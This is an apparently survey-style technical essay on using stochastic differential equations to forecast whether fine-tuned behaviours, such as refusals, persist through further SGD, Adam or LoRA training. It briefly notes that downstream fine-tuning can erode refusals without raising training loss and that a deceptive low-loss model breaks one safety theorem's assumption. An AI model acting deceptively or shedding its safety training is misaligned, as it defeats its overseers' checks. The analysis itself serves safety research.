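# Predicting whether fine-tuned behaviour will last: what stochastic differential equation models of SGD can and cannot say

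## Fine-tuned behaviour and the equations used to model training

Fine-tuning takes a neural network that has already learned a general task and trains it further on a smaller set of examples, chosen to change how it behaves. Developers use it to turn a language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text, into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Training usually continues after that. The developer may extend the run or change its step size, and anyone who can download the finished model can fine-tune it again on other data. Any of these may weaken the behaviour or leave it unchanged. One way to forecast which will happen is to replace the many small random steps of training with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), an equation for a quantity that changes partly by rule and partly at random, and use it to calculate how training will probably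 change the network.

### Training as motion of the weights

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights; Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey written for mathematicians, puts the count at up to trillions. Write $w$ for the whole list. A loss $L(w)$ scores the network's errors on a body of data. For a language model it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word or word-fragment that actually came next, averaged over the data. The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ collects the slopes of the loss in every weight, and gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a short way against it:

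$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta \nabla L(w_k).$$

The number $\eta$ is the learning rate. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass through all the data at every step, so in practice each step uses a minibatch, a small random sample of $S$ examples. This method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The difference between the minibatch gradient and the full gradient is the gradient noise. It averages to zero, and its variance is proportional to $1/S$.

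Pre-training, the long first phase, starts from random weights and covers a vast range of text. Fine-tuning follows the same kind of update rule from a much better starting point, usually for far fewer steps. The better starting point helps the forecaster. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) warn in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* that their approximations often fail in the early search phase of training and become reasonable once the weights are near a solution.

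If the learning rate shrinks towards zero while the number of steps grows to match, the steps merge into a smooth curve, $dw/dt = -\nabla L(w)$, with time $t = k\eta$. This is gradient flow, and it has no randomness in it. Brownian motion puts the randomness back. It is a continuous random path $W_t$ whose change over any interval of length $s$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $s$, independent of everything before. Its typical displacement grows with the square root of time, so four times as long takes it only twice as far. Adding it to gradient flow gives the equation that Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, take as the standard model of SGD, and that the next section derives:

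$$dw_t = -\nabla L(w_t)\,dt + \sqrt{\eta/S}\;C(w_t)^{1/2}\,dW_t.$$

The first term is the drift and the second is the diffusion. The matrix $C$ describes how much, and in which directions, the gradient varies from one training example to another. The ratio $\eta/S$ is the noise scale. The process is roughly like a ball with no momentum in a shaken bowl. The slope supplies the drift, the shaking supplies the diffusion, and a large enough shake can send the ball over the rim.

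### Curvature in one weight and in many

For a single weight $w$ with loss $L(w) = \tfrac12 h w^2$, the slope is $hw$ and the curvature, or second derivative, is $h$. Under gradient flow, a weight that starts at $w_0$ is at $w_0 e^{-ht}$ after time $t$, so it returns quickly towards the minimum at zero when the curvature is large and barely moves when the loss is nearly flat.

*Stochastic modified equations and adaptive stochastic gradient algorithms* (Li, Tai and E, 2015) solves a case with $h = 2$ and noise. There are two training examples, with losses $(w-1)^2 - 1$ and $(w+1)^2 - 1$, which average to $w^2$. Each step picks one example at random and pulls the weight towards its minimum at $+1$ or $-1$, although the average loss is lowest at 0. When the weight starts at $w = 1$ and the learning rate is 0.005, the mean of the solution decays exponentially to zero while its standard deviation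 rises from zero to about 0.07. The two are equal after about 264 steps. Before then the descent dominates, and afterwards the weight mostly jitters around zero for as long as the run continues at that learning rate. Averages over 5,000 simulated SGD runs agreed well with the predicted mean and standard deviation.

The equation approximates the distribution of SGD runs, so it can forecast the fraction of repeated runs that would end in a given state. It cannot trace one particular run, because its Brownian path is unrelated to the order in which a real run draws its examples.

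With many weights, the second derivatives form a matrix, the Hessian $H$. Near a minimum $w^*$, a small displacement $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$. Each eigenvector of $H$ is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue takes the place of $h$ along that direction. The largest eigenvalue is the sharpness. Huang and Deng report that studies of trained deep networks consistently find a few large eigenvalues and many more close to zero. Most directions are therefore nearly flat, so moving the weights along them barely changes the training loss, and the drift does little to move them back.

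### Training loss and behaviour loss

The SDE describes only how the weights change, so a claim about refusal, or any other behaviour, also needs a map from weights to behaviour. The forecaster has to build this map by fixing a set of prompts and defining a second loss on the model's responses to them, one that rises as the behaviour weakens. The current training run may never compute this behaviour loss.

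A convenient choice compares the response probabilities of the original fine-tuned model, $p$, with those of the model after its weights have moved, $q$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

summed over possible responses $y$. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Average it over the prompts to get a behaviour loss $B(\delta)$. Because $B$ has its minimum at $\delta = 0$, it has no linear term there, and for small displacements

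$$B(\delta) \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta.$$

The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which Levine identifies as the Hessian of a KL divergence at its optimum. It has the same role for the behaviour that $H$ has for the training loss. The responses are sensitive to a displacement $\delta$ when $\delta^\top F\delta$ is large.

Suppose one weight sets the log-odds of refusing a certain prompt, and the model refuses 95% of the time. The Fisher matrix is then a single number, $F = 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$. Lowering the weight by 0.5 reduces the refusal rate to 92%; the exact divergence is 0.0069, and the quadratic formula gives 0.0059. Lowering it by 2 reduces the rate to 72%; the exact divergence is 0.177, and the formula gives 0.095. The formula therefore approximates the divergence well when the loss of behaviour is small, but understates it by nearly half for this larger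 loss.

KL divergence also counts changes that don't matter for the behaviour being studied. A model that refuses as often as before but in different words has a positive KL divergence from the original, so a large KL divergence does not show that the model refuses less. But a small one rules out a large loss of refusal on the prompts used to measure it. By Pinsker's inequality, if the average KL divergence on those prompts is at most $B$, the average refusal rate on them cannot change by more than $\sqrt{B/2}$.

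$H$ and $F$ can differ. They would be equal if the training loss were the usual log-probability loss, the model matched its data exactly, and the training prompts were the same as the behaviour prompts, but a run on other data breaks the last condition. The danger is in directions where $H$ has small curvature and $F$ has large curvature, because the behaviour can change a good deal along them while the training loss barely changes.

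Networks do differ in this way. Levine gives the example of an agent trained to collect a coin that always sat at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to move right, and the error showed only when the coin was somewhere else. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes in its Alignment Project agenda that training runs with identical architectures can produce qualitatively different solutions, some that memorise and others that generalise.

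Some theorems rule out the problem by assumption. *Avoiding Unsafe Sets When Training with Langevin Dynamics* (Oberman, 2026) treats unwanted behaviour as a region of weight space and bounds the probability that a noisy training run is inside it. The bound assumes that all weights in the region have a training loss above some threshold. Oberman states that a deceptive model with a low loss violates this assumption. A more ordinary case could violate it too, since a model being fine-tuned on cooking recipes could stop refusing dangerous requests without any increase in its training loss.

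Even where the hypothesis holds, a forecast has to specify a time as well as a behaviour, because a behaviour that is unlikely at the end of a run can be likely partway through. In Oberman's one-weight example, the weight starts at 10 and settles around 0, and the unwanted region is the interval from 4 to 6. The probability that the weight is in that interval is about 0.003% at equilibrium, but about 75% partway through the run, because the weight crosses the interval on its way to 0.

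A large change in the weights may also leave every response unchanged, because networks in separate regions of weight space sometimes compute the same function.

### Three questions that need different calculations

Whether fine-tuned behaviour will last has no single answer, because the equation that describes training depends on what happens next. Farid (2026) points out in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that this equation changes whenever the data, the learning-rate schedule or the optimiser's rescaling of the gradient changes.

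Continued training keeps the same objective, data distribution and learning rate, so the drift and diffusion terms stay the same. The forecaster then has to estimate how far noise will move the weights. The weights can move gradually within a basin, a region of low loss, and this movement depends mostly on the flat directions. They can also jump over a barrier, the rise in loss that separates one basin from another. Estimating the chance of a jump requires an escape time, the mean time noise takes to carry the weights over the barrier.

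A changed schedule keeps the same loss but varies the learning rate over time. Li and colleagues write this as a factor $u_t$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies both the drift and the noise. In the one-weight quadratic loss with constant gradient noise, halving the learning rate halves the weight's eventual variance and doubles the number of steps needed to reach it. A lower rate therefore makes the weights fluctuate less but return more slowly after a displacement, so a forecast made for one schedule can't be converted to another just by rescaling time.

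Downstream fine-tuning, by another party on different data, is the most important case for models with downloadable weights. It replaces the loss, so the old minimum is usually no longer a minimum. Suppose the original run left the weight $w$ at 0 and the new loss is $\tfrac12 c(w-m)^2$. Gradient flow alone then moves the weight to $m(1-e^{-ct})$ at time $t$, and a behaviour loss of $\tfrac12 F w^2$ rises steadily towards $\tfrac12 F m^2$. This takes no noise, and the weight crosses no barrier in the new loss. Escape-time analysis, the most elaborate part of the diffusion theory, is therefore least useful here. An escape time of a million steps, even if correct under the old loss, does not predict how long the behaviour will last under the new one.

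### How the approach developed

The barrier-crossing part of the theory is much older than deep learning. Hendrik Kramers published a diffusion model of chemical reactions in 1940. In his model, the mean time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with the barrier's height. Researchers in stochastic approximation later connected random iterative algorithms to differential equations, mainly to prove that the algorithms converge.

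Researchers began using SDEs to study the detailed behaviour of SGD in 2015. Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, credit two independent works from 2015, their own and one by Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, and call the arguments in both heuristic. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2016), in *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, and again in their longer 2017 paper, treated SGD near a minimum as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which is Brownian motion with a linear pull towards a fixed point. They wanted a computationally efficient method of Bayesian inference and did not study whether learned behaviour persists, but they cited Kramers to explain why a run can stay near one minimum for a very long time.

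Li, Tai and E gave a rigorous proof in the 2017 version of their first paper, for a loss that averages over finitely many examples, and later extended it to more general losses and to SGD with momentum. Under their theorems, the error over a fixed stretch of training time shrinks as the learning rate does. Perko (2025), in *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization*, notes that the basic SDE has the same order of accuracy as plain gradient flow, with an error proportional to the learning rate in both. In a worked case of linear regression, Perko found that the SDE was usually the better of the two. The SDE is mainly useful to a forecaster because it describes spread and escape, which gradient flow leaves out.

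This mathematics was not applied to lasting behaviour until 2026, when *Non-Equilibrium Stochastic Dynamics as a Unified Framework for Insight and Repetitive Learning* used Kramers' formula to model a network that learns one task after another. The rate of escape depends on the barrier height divided by the temperature, which is the strength of the noise in a simplified model where noise is equal in all directions. When the temperature is one fifth of the barrier height, halving the temperature makes escape about 150 times slower. The paper treats slow escape as a defect because it keeps the network from learning anything new, but slow escape would be desirable to someone who wants a fine-tuned model to keep refusing certain requests.

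In November, Wang and Zhu (2026) made the link explicit in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, presenting a mean escape time as a measure of how long a learned behaviour persists under continued noisy training. They solved a problem from the Math for AI Safety repository, the collection of open problems that accompanies Levine's survey. Their formula covers basins whose lowest points form a connected set with flat directions, instead of a single point. They attach two conditions to the behavioural interpretation. First, someone must show from the model's predictions or internal representations that the two basins correspond to different behaviours. Second, the formula gives a mean, so calculating the chance of losing the behaviour within a given number of steps requires the whole distribution of escape times.

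## Writing the equation for a fine-tuning run

The SDE for plain SGD has two terms, both derived from a single step of SGD. The drift term matches the average movement of the weights, and the diffusion term matches the spread around that average. Most of what developers do in fine-tuning changes at least one of these terms, so a forecaster needs to know where each comes from to write the right equation for a run.

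### Matching one step

Suppose the $S$ examples in each minibatch are independent random draws from the training data, and let $C(w)$ be the covariance matrix of the gradient on one such draw. Averaging over $S$ examples divides the covariance by $S$, and multiplying by the learning rate $\eta$ multiplies it by $\eta^2$. From weights $w$, one step therefore has

$$\text{mean} = -\eta\nabla L(w), \qquad \text{covariance} = \frac{\eta^2}{S}\,C(w).$$

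A general SDE has the form $dw_t = b\,dt + D^{1/2}\,dW_t$. Over a short time $\Delta t$ it moves the weights by $b\,\Delta t$ on average, with covariance $D\,\Delta t$. Let each SGD step take a time $\eta$, so that $t = \eta k$ after $k$ steps. The means agree if $b = -\nabla L$, and the covariances agree if $D = (\eta/S)\,C$. The result is

$$dw_t = -\nabla L(w_t)\,dt + \sqrt{\eta/S}\;C(w_t)^{1/2}\,dW_t.$$

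The step's covariance contains $\eta^2$, but the equation contains only $\eta$ because the other factor of $\eta$ is the length of the time step. Li and colleagues motivate the equation this way.

The argument uses only the mean and covariance of the noise. In the problem with two examples, whose losses average to $w^2$, the gradient noise is $+2$ or $-2$, which is far from Gaussian. Yet with $\eta = 0.005$ the SDE gives a long-run variance of 0.005, close to the exact SGD value of $\eta/(1-\eta) = 0.005025$. The distribution of the individual noise terms hardly matters because the sum of many small independent terms is nearly Gaussian.

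### What first-order accuracy means

Write $w_k$ for the weights after $k$ steps of SGD and $X_t$ for the solution of the SDE. Li and colleagues call $X$ an order-$\alpha$ weak approximation if, for every sufficiently smooth test function $g$ that grows no faster than a polynomial, there is a constant $K$ such that

$$\max_{k\,\le\,T/\eta}\;\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\,g(w_k) - \mathbb{E}\,g(X_{k\eta})\,\bigr| \le K\eta^{\alpha}.$$

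The constant may depend on $g$, on the loss and on the model time $T$, but not on $\eta$. The SDE above is first order, meaning $\alpha = 1$. Each step contributes an error of order $\eta^2$, so the total error over $T/\eta$ steps is of order $\eta$.

In the same two-example problem, if the weight starts at 1, the SDE predicts a mean of $e^{-2} = 0.13534$ at $t = 1$. With $\eta = 0.005$, SGD takes 200 steps to reach $t = 1$ and its mean is $0.99^{200} = 0.13398$, so the SDE's error is 0.00136. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps halves the error to 0.00068.

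A forecaster can take $g$ to be the behaviour loss or the probability of refusal, both of which vary smoothly with the weights if the network is smooth. The theorem does not cover the share of prompts refused by a model that always gives its most probable response, because that share jumps when a small change in the weights changes which response is most probable. The theorem also applies only over a finite time $T$, and $K$ can grow with $T$, so a good approximation over one fine-tuning run does not guarantee a good approximation of a rare escape that would take a thousand times longer.

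Gradient flow matches this order of accuracy because the noise term vanishes if $\eta$ shrinks while the batch size stays fixed. Wang, Malladi and colleagues (2023) state in *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* that the noise survives in the limit only if its standard deviation grows like $1/\sqrt{\eta}$, which means shrinking the batch in proportion to the learning rate. A batch can't be smaller than one example, so no real sequence of runs reaches this limit.

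### The second-order correction

SGD moves in a straight line for the whole of each step, while gradient flow bends as the slope changes under it. A Taylor expansion shows the difference. Over a time $\eta$, gradient flow moves the weights by

$$-\eta\nabla L + \tfrac12\eta^2\,\nabla^2 L\,\nabla L + \dots,$$

where $\nabla^2 L$ is the Hessian, and the average SGD step has only the first term. Adding $-\tfrac{\eta}{2}\nabla^2 L\,\nabla L$ to the drift cancels the difference. Since the gradient of $|\nabla L|^2$ is $2\,\nabla^2 L\,\nabla L$, this amounts to replacing the loss in the drift by

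$$\tilde L(w) = L(w) + \frac{\eta}{4}\,|\nabla L(w)|^2.$$

Perko calls the resulting SDE, whose diffusion term is unchanged, a second-order stochastic modified equation. In the two-example problem, $\tilde L = (1+\eta)w^2$, and the predicted mean at $t = 1$ becomes $e^{-2.01} = 0.133989$. The exact value is 0.133980, so the error is about 150 times smaller than before.

Along a direction with curvature $h$, the correction strengthens the pull towards the minimum by a fraction $\eta h/2$, which is 5% for $\eta = 0.001$ and $h = 100$. At $\eta h = 2$ the correction is as large as the original drift and gradient descent on a quadratic loss no longer converges, so a small-step expansion is not useful there.

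### Schedules and the linear scaling rule

A schedule's factor $u_t$ appears in both the drift and the diffusion because it multiplies the mean step by $u_t$ and the covariance by $u_t^2$, and diffusion is the square root of covariance, as Perko (2025), in *Towards Continuous-Time Approximations for Stochastic Gradient Descent without Replacement*, explains:

$$dw_t = -u_t\nabla L(w_t)\,dt + u_t\sqrt{\eta/S}\;C(w_t)^{1/2}\,dW_t.$$

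Time is often easier to measure as the sum of the learning rates used so far. The drift is then $-\nabla L$ again, and the noise scale is the current learning rate divided by the batch size. A run of 1,000 steps whose learning rate falls linearly from 0.001 to zero lasts for a time of 0.5, instead of 1 at a constant rate of 0.001, and its noise fades. Lu (2025), in *First and Second Order Approximations to Stochastic Gradient Descent Methods with Momentum Terms*, also treats schedules for momentum, but assumes that each learning rate is constant or strictly decreasing. This excludes warm-up, the rise in learning rate at the start of many runs.

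The batch size appears in the SDE only through $\eta/S$. The linear scaling rule, which multiplies both $\eta$ and $S$ by the same factor $\kappa$, therefore leaves the equation unchanged. The run reaches the same model time in $1/\kappa$ as many steps, having processed the same number of examples. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Malladi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) reports that practitioners found the rule by experiment, and that an early analysis wrongly suggested that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size. The quantity to preserve is the noise per unit of model time, because a run with larger batches takes fewer steps over the same data. Keeping the noise in each step constant would instead mean keeping $\eta^2/S$ constant, which gives a square root. Because the linear rule raises the learning rate for larger batches, the SDE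 describes the large-batch run less accurately than the small-batch one.

### Momentum

SGD with momentum moves the weights along a running sum of past gradients:

$$m_{k+1} = \beta m_k + g_k, \qquad w_{k+1} = w_k - \gamma m_{k+1}.$$

With momentum, each gradient $g_k$ also contributes to later steps, so its total weight is $\gamma(1 + \beta + \beta^2 + \dots) = \gamma/(1-\beta)$. To a first approximation, the forecaster can therefore use the SDE for plain SGD with $\eta = \gamma/(1-\beta)$. For the common choice $\beta = 0.9$, the effective learning rate and the noise scale are both ten times what they would be with $\eta = \gamma$.

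Momentum averages gradients, which reduces the noise in each step but barely changes the total over many steps. In an example from Wang and colleagues with a constant average gradient and Gaussian noise, momentum of 0.9 divides the variance of one step by 19 at the same effective learning rate. But successive steps share much of their noise, so it adds up instead of cancelling. After 1,000 steps, the total variance is less than 1% below that of plain SGD. For general losses, they prove that SGD with momentum and plain SGD stay within a distance of order $\sqrt{\eta/(1-\beta)}$ in the weak sense, a looser guarantee than first order.

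They also fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model used here for classification, on five tasks with 512 examples per class. On one sentiment task, accuracy was 94.0% both with and without momentum. The largest gap was on an inference task, with 88.4% accuracy with momentum and 87.7% without. Momentum did help image classifiers trained with large batches, where the best learning rates were high. When the researchers modified such a run to follow its SDE more closely, the advantage shrank until momentum had no clear benefit. These results support using one equation for training with and without momentum at low learning rates, but the experiments compared task performance and did not test how long any earlier behaviour lasts.

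### Adam and sign-based methods

Language models are usually trained with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how much each average depends on older gradients. Apart from a correction early in the run, it moves each weight by $-\eta\,m/(\sqrt v + \epsilon)$, where the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. RMSprop is simpler and uses the latest gradient in place of $m$.

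The division changes how batch size enters the equation. Suppose the noise in a weight's gradient is much larger than its mean, and let $c$ be the variance of that weight's gradient across examples. Then $\sqrt v \approx \sqrt{c/S}$, and after $k$ steps of RMSprop the weight has moved by

$$\text{mean} \approx -k\eta\sqrt{S}\,\frac{\partial_i L}{\sqrt c}, \qquad \text{variance} \approx k\eta^2,$$

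where $\partial_i L$ is its average gradient, here held constant. The variance no longer depends on the batch size, because dividing by the noise has normalised it. If the batch grows by a factor $\kappa$ and the number of steps falls by the same factor, both quantities stay the same only when $\eta$ grows by $\sqrt\kappa$. This is the square-root scaling rule, and the natural clock for it is $t = k\eta^2$.

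Malladi and colleagues turn this sketch into a theorem for general losses. Their equation for RMSprop is

$$dw_t = -P_t^{-1}\Bigl(\nabla L(w_t)\,dt + \tfrac{\eta}{\sqrt S}\,C(w_t)^{1/2}\,dW_t\Bigr),$$

where $P_t$ is a diagonal matrix containing the current noise estimate for each weight. The estimates follow an equation of their own, so the state of the system is larger than the list of weights. Adam adds a third equation, for $m$. To keep all of them unchanged, the full rule also multiplies $1-\beta_1$ and $1-\beta_2$ by $\kappa$ and divides $\epsilon$ by $\sqrt\kappa$. With the usual $\beta_1 = 0.9$, this becomes impossible beyond a tenfold increase in batch size, since $\beta_1$ would be negative.

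The evidence for the rule comes mostly from training models from scratch. On the small image dataset CIFAR-10, test accuracy varied by at most 3 percentage points as the batch size grew from 256 to 8,192. On the larger ImageNet, the square-root rule worked much better than a linear one. The researchers also pre-trained RoBERTa-large at four batch sizes under the rule, then fine-tuned each model on standard language tasks, with a new search for the best learning rate and, on most tasks, the best batch size. The models performed similarly, with accuracy on the sentiment task ranging from 92.0% to 92.9%. This shows that pre-training under the rule gave comparable starting points, but it doesn't test whether the rule preserves the course of a fine-tuning run.

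The theorem requires gradient noise to dominate the average gradient. Malladi and colleagues measured this on image classifiers and found that it held for small batches, but for large ones only towards the end of training. Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs*, drop the requirement by keeping the squared average gradient in the equation for $v$, and report that their SDE follows Adam more closely. They also multiply the learning rate by $\sqrt\kappa$, but they multiply $1-\beta_1$ and $1-\beta_2$ by $\sqrt\kappa$ instead of $\kappa$, because they aim to preserve a bound on the final loss, not the whole process. *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) finds a range of possible limits for RMSprop and Adam, and only one end of that range agrees with the square-root rule. The SDE for Adam therefore depends on an assumption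 about how the settings change together, and a forecast should include that assumption.

SignSGD is the simplest example of how adaptive methods change the effect of gradient noise. It moves every weight by exactly $\eta$ in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient. If a weight's minibatch gradient has mean $\partial_i L$ and much larger Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues show that its drift is $-\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\partial_i L/\sigma$. Noise weakens this drift because a noisy gradient often has the wrong sign, whereas in plain SGD noise affects only the diffusion. Near a minimum with curvature $h$, the long-run variance of a weight is $\eta\sigma^2/2h$ under SGD and about $\sqrt{\pi/2}\;\eta\sigma/2h$ under SignSGD. Quadrupling the batch at a fixed learning rate halves $\sigma$, which cuts the variance to a quarter under SGD but only to a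 half under SignSGD. The variance they derive for Adam is also proportional to $\sigma$.

### A run of 1,000 steps, converted

A fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps of plain SGD, with batches of 16 and a learning rate of 0.001, lasts for a model time of $1{,}000 \times 0.001 = 1$ and has a noise scale of $0.001/16 = 6.25 \times 10^{-5}$. Over the run, a displacement along a direction with curvature 1 shrinks to $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of its starting size, while 99% of a displacement remains along a direction with curvature 0.01. If the loss is exactly flat in some direction and the gradient there has variance 1 across examples, noise alone gives the weights a standard deviation of $\sqrt{6.25 \times 10^{-5}} \approx 0.008$ in that direction by the end.

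With Adam at a typical learning rate of $\eta = 10^{-5}$, a run of $k = 1000$ steps with batch size $S = 16$ covers a time of $k\eta^2 = 10^{-7}$ in the equation, and the constant that sets the noise is $\eta/\sqrt S = 2.5 \times 10^{-6}$. Doubling the batch size to 32 and halving the number of steps would keep the amount of data the same.

| Run | Learning rate | Steps | Model time | Noise setting |
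|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, batch 16 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | $6.25\times10^{-5}$ |
| SGD, batch 32, linear rule | 0.002 | 500 | 1 | $6.25\times10^{-5}$ |
| SGD, batch 32, square-root rule | 0.00141 | 500 | 0.71 | $4.4\times10^{-5}$ |
| Adam, batch 16 | $10^{-5}$ | 1,000 | $10^{-7}$ | $2.5\times10^{-6}$ |
| Adam, batch 32, square-root rule | $1.41\times10^{-5}$ | 500 | $10^{-7}$ | $2.5\times10^{-6}$ |
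| Adam, batch 32, linear rule | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 500 | $2\times10^{-7}$ | $3.5\times10^{-6}$ |

Only rows for the same optimiser are comparable, because the noise setting is $\eta/S$ for SGD and $\eta/\sqrt S$ for Adam, and the two clocks have different units. With SGD, the square-root rule halves the variance along the flat direction, since that variance is the product of the last two columns. With Adam, the linear rule doubles the variance of each weight's random movement, so the typical size of the movement grows by about 41%. For Adam, the square-root rule of Malladi and colleagues would also change $\beta_1$ from 0.9 to 0.8 and $\beta_2$ from 0.999 to 0.998.

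Developers who tune their settings may not end up near either rule. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) tuned the settings of a language model with 30 million parameters. As the batch grew from 1 to 1,024, Adam's best learning rate rose by a factor of about 3, where the square-root rule gives 32. Their rule for $\beta_2$, which keeps the averaging period fixed in the amount of text processed, nearly matches that of Malladi and colleagues when $\beta_2$ is close to 1, but they found that $\beta_1 = 0.9$ worked well at every batch size. These results are consistent with the SDE, because a scaling rule gives the settings that reproduce a run, which need not be the settings that minimise its loss. Two well-tuned runs on the same data can therefore have very different noise. On the clock $k\eta^2$, the batch-1 run lasts more than a hundred times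 as long as the batch-1,024 run.

The same work makes plain SGD more relevant to language models than it once seemed. SGD with batch size 1 and no momentum trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to about the same loss as AdamW, a common variant of Adam, with batch size 512. Marek and colleagues tried four learning rates for SGD and used published default settings for AdamW. On a smaller model, where they tuned the learning rate of both, SGD was slightly worse. Those runs were all pre-training, and their fine-tuning experiment, on a 4-billion-parameter model, compared Adam with low-rank adapters and a memory-saving relative of Adam.

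### Several passes over a small dataset

The derivation assumed independent draws, but fine-tuning usually shuffles a small dataset and goes through all of it, which is one epoch, before using any example again. If the weights hardly move during an epoch, the minibatch gradients average to the full gradient and the gradient noise sums to zero, whereas Brownian motion does not tend to return to its starting point.

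If the 16,000 examples in the SGD run above are four passes over 4,000, independent sampling gives a variance along the flat direction of $6.25 \times 10^{-5}$ at the end of the run. With sampling without replacement, the noise cancels over each epoch, so the variance is zero at the end of every epoch and never more than a sixteenth of that value in between. The cancellation is only approximate in a real network, because gradients change as the weights move, but the standard SDE can still greatly overestimate how far noise moves the weights in a run with many epochs.

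Perko replaces Brownian motion with an "epoched Brownian motion", whose path repeats every epoch if the examples keep the same order. If they are reshuffled, the path varies within each epoch but covers the same total displacement. That total is the difference between the average gradient of the dataset and that of the wider population it came from. Each epoch adds this displacement again, and under a suitably decaying learning rate and a strongly convex loss (one that curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount) the weights settle at a point that depends on the dataset. A forecaster can account for this by letting $L$ be the loss on the actual fine-tuning set, which makes the repeated displacement part of the drift. The equation is still a heuristic, because Perko's thesis leaves a rigorous proof of its accuracy to future work.

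### Low-rank adapters

Many developers don't train all of a model's weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each chosen weight matrix $M_0$ and trains two thin matrices $P$ and $Q$ whose product is added to it:

$$M = M_0 + sPQ.$$

Here $s$ is a constant, $P$ has $r$ columns and $Q$ has $r$ rows. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and $r = 16$, this leaves 131,072 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. The SDE keeps its form if $w$ stands for the entries of $P$ and $Q$. *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* (2026) derives the noise-free part of the SDE, which is gradient flow for the two factors, and finds the same limit whether training updates them together or in turn.

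The noise, however, acts in a different space. If $G$ is the minibatch gradient for the full matrix, the gradients for the factors are $sGQ^\top$ for $P$ and $sP^\top G$ for $Q$, as *SDS-LoRA* (2026) sets out. One step of SGD on the factors therefore changes the full matrix by approximately

$$\Delta M \approx -\eta s^2\bigl(G\,Q^\top Q + P P^\top G\bigr).$$

In this expression, each factor filters and rescales both the average gradient and its noise. Training usually starts with $P = 0$, which leaves only the first term. The 16 rows of $Q$ then limit the update to 16 of the 4,096 input directions, so gradient noise in the other directions has no effect at first. Doubling $Q$ would quadruple the first term, just as a fourfold learning rate would. Two runs with the same $\eta/S$ can therefore have very different amounts of noise in their weight updates, and the amount changes as the factors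 grow. The approximation also leaves out the product of the two factors' changes. The average of this product can be nonzero even when the average gradient is zero, so noise can add a small drift.

The factors have flat directions that the original weights lack. Doubling $P$ and halving $Q$ leaves $M$, and hence every response, unchanged, but it changes how noise in the next step affects $M$. *ODELoRA* (2026) notes that applying SGD or Adam directly to the factors can make training differ substantially from full fine-tuning. A forecast for a LoRA run needs the gradient covariance, the Hessian and the Fisher matrix for $P$ and $Q$, because values measured for full fine-tuning describe a different process.

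## Checking whether the equation describes the run

A forecaster can derive the right SDE for a run and still get a wrong forecast, because the derivation assumes small steps and a limited time. The forecaster therefore has to check separately whether the steps are too large for the curvature, whether training settles at the edge of stability, whether large movements are more common than the equation predicts, and whether the forecast extends past the time any theorem covers.

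### Step size against curvature

The first thing to compute is $\eta h$, the learning rate times the curvature, in the sharpest directions. Each step of SGD multiplies the average displacement along a direction by $1-\eta h$, while the SDE multiplies it by $e^{-\eta h}$. At $\eta h = 0.1$ these factors are 0.900 and 0.905. At $\eta h = 1$ one step of SGD brings the average displacement to zero, while the SDE leaves 37% of it.

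The SDE makes a similar error in predicting the spread of the weights. If the minibatch gradient noise has a constant variance $d$, the exact long-run variance of a weight under SGD is $\eta d/\bigl(h(2-\eta h)\bigr)$. The SDE gives $\eta d/2h$, which is too small by a fraction $\eta h/2$. At the learning rate of 0.001 from the earlier SGD example, that is 5% along a direction with curvature 100 and 50% along a direction with curvature 1,000. In a quadratic model, the exact step-by-step recursion is as easy to compute as the SDE, so a forecaster can run both. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports that the SDE, the recursion and simulated runs gave almost identical final losses for a simple model.

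Curvature can also vary from one minibatch to the next, and then the error can be much worse. Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, give an example with one weight. The loss on minibatch $k$ is $G_k w + \tfrac12 H_k w^2$, where $G_k$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $d$, and $H_k$ is Gaussian with mean $h$ and variance $\Gamma$. One step of SGD is

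$$w_{k+1} = (1-\eta H_k)\,w_k - \eta G_k,$$

so the mean squared distance from the minimum, $V$, follows

$$V_{k+1} = \bigl[(1-\eta h)^2 + \eta^2\Gamma\bigr]V_k + \eta^2 d.$$

In the SDE, the variance of the gradient noise is $d + \Gamma w^2$, which gives

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = (-2h + \eta\Gamma)\,V + \eta d.$$

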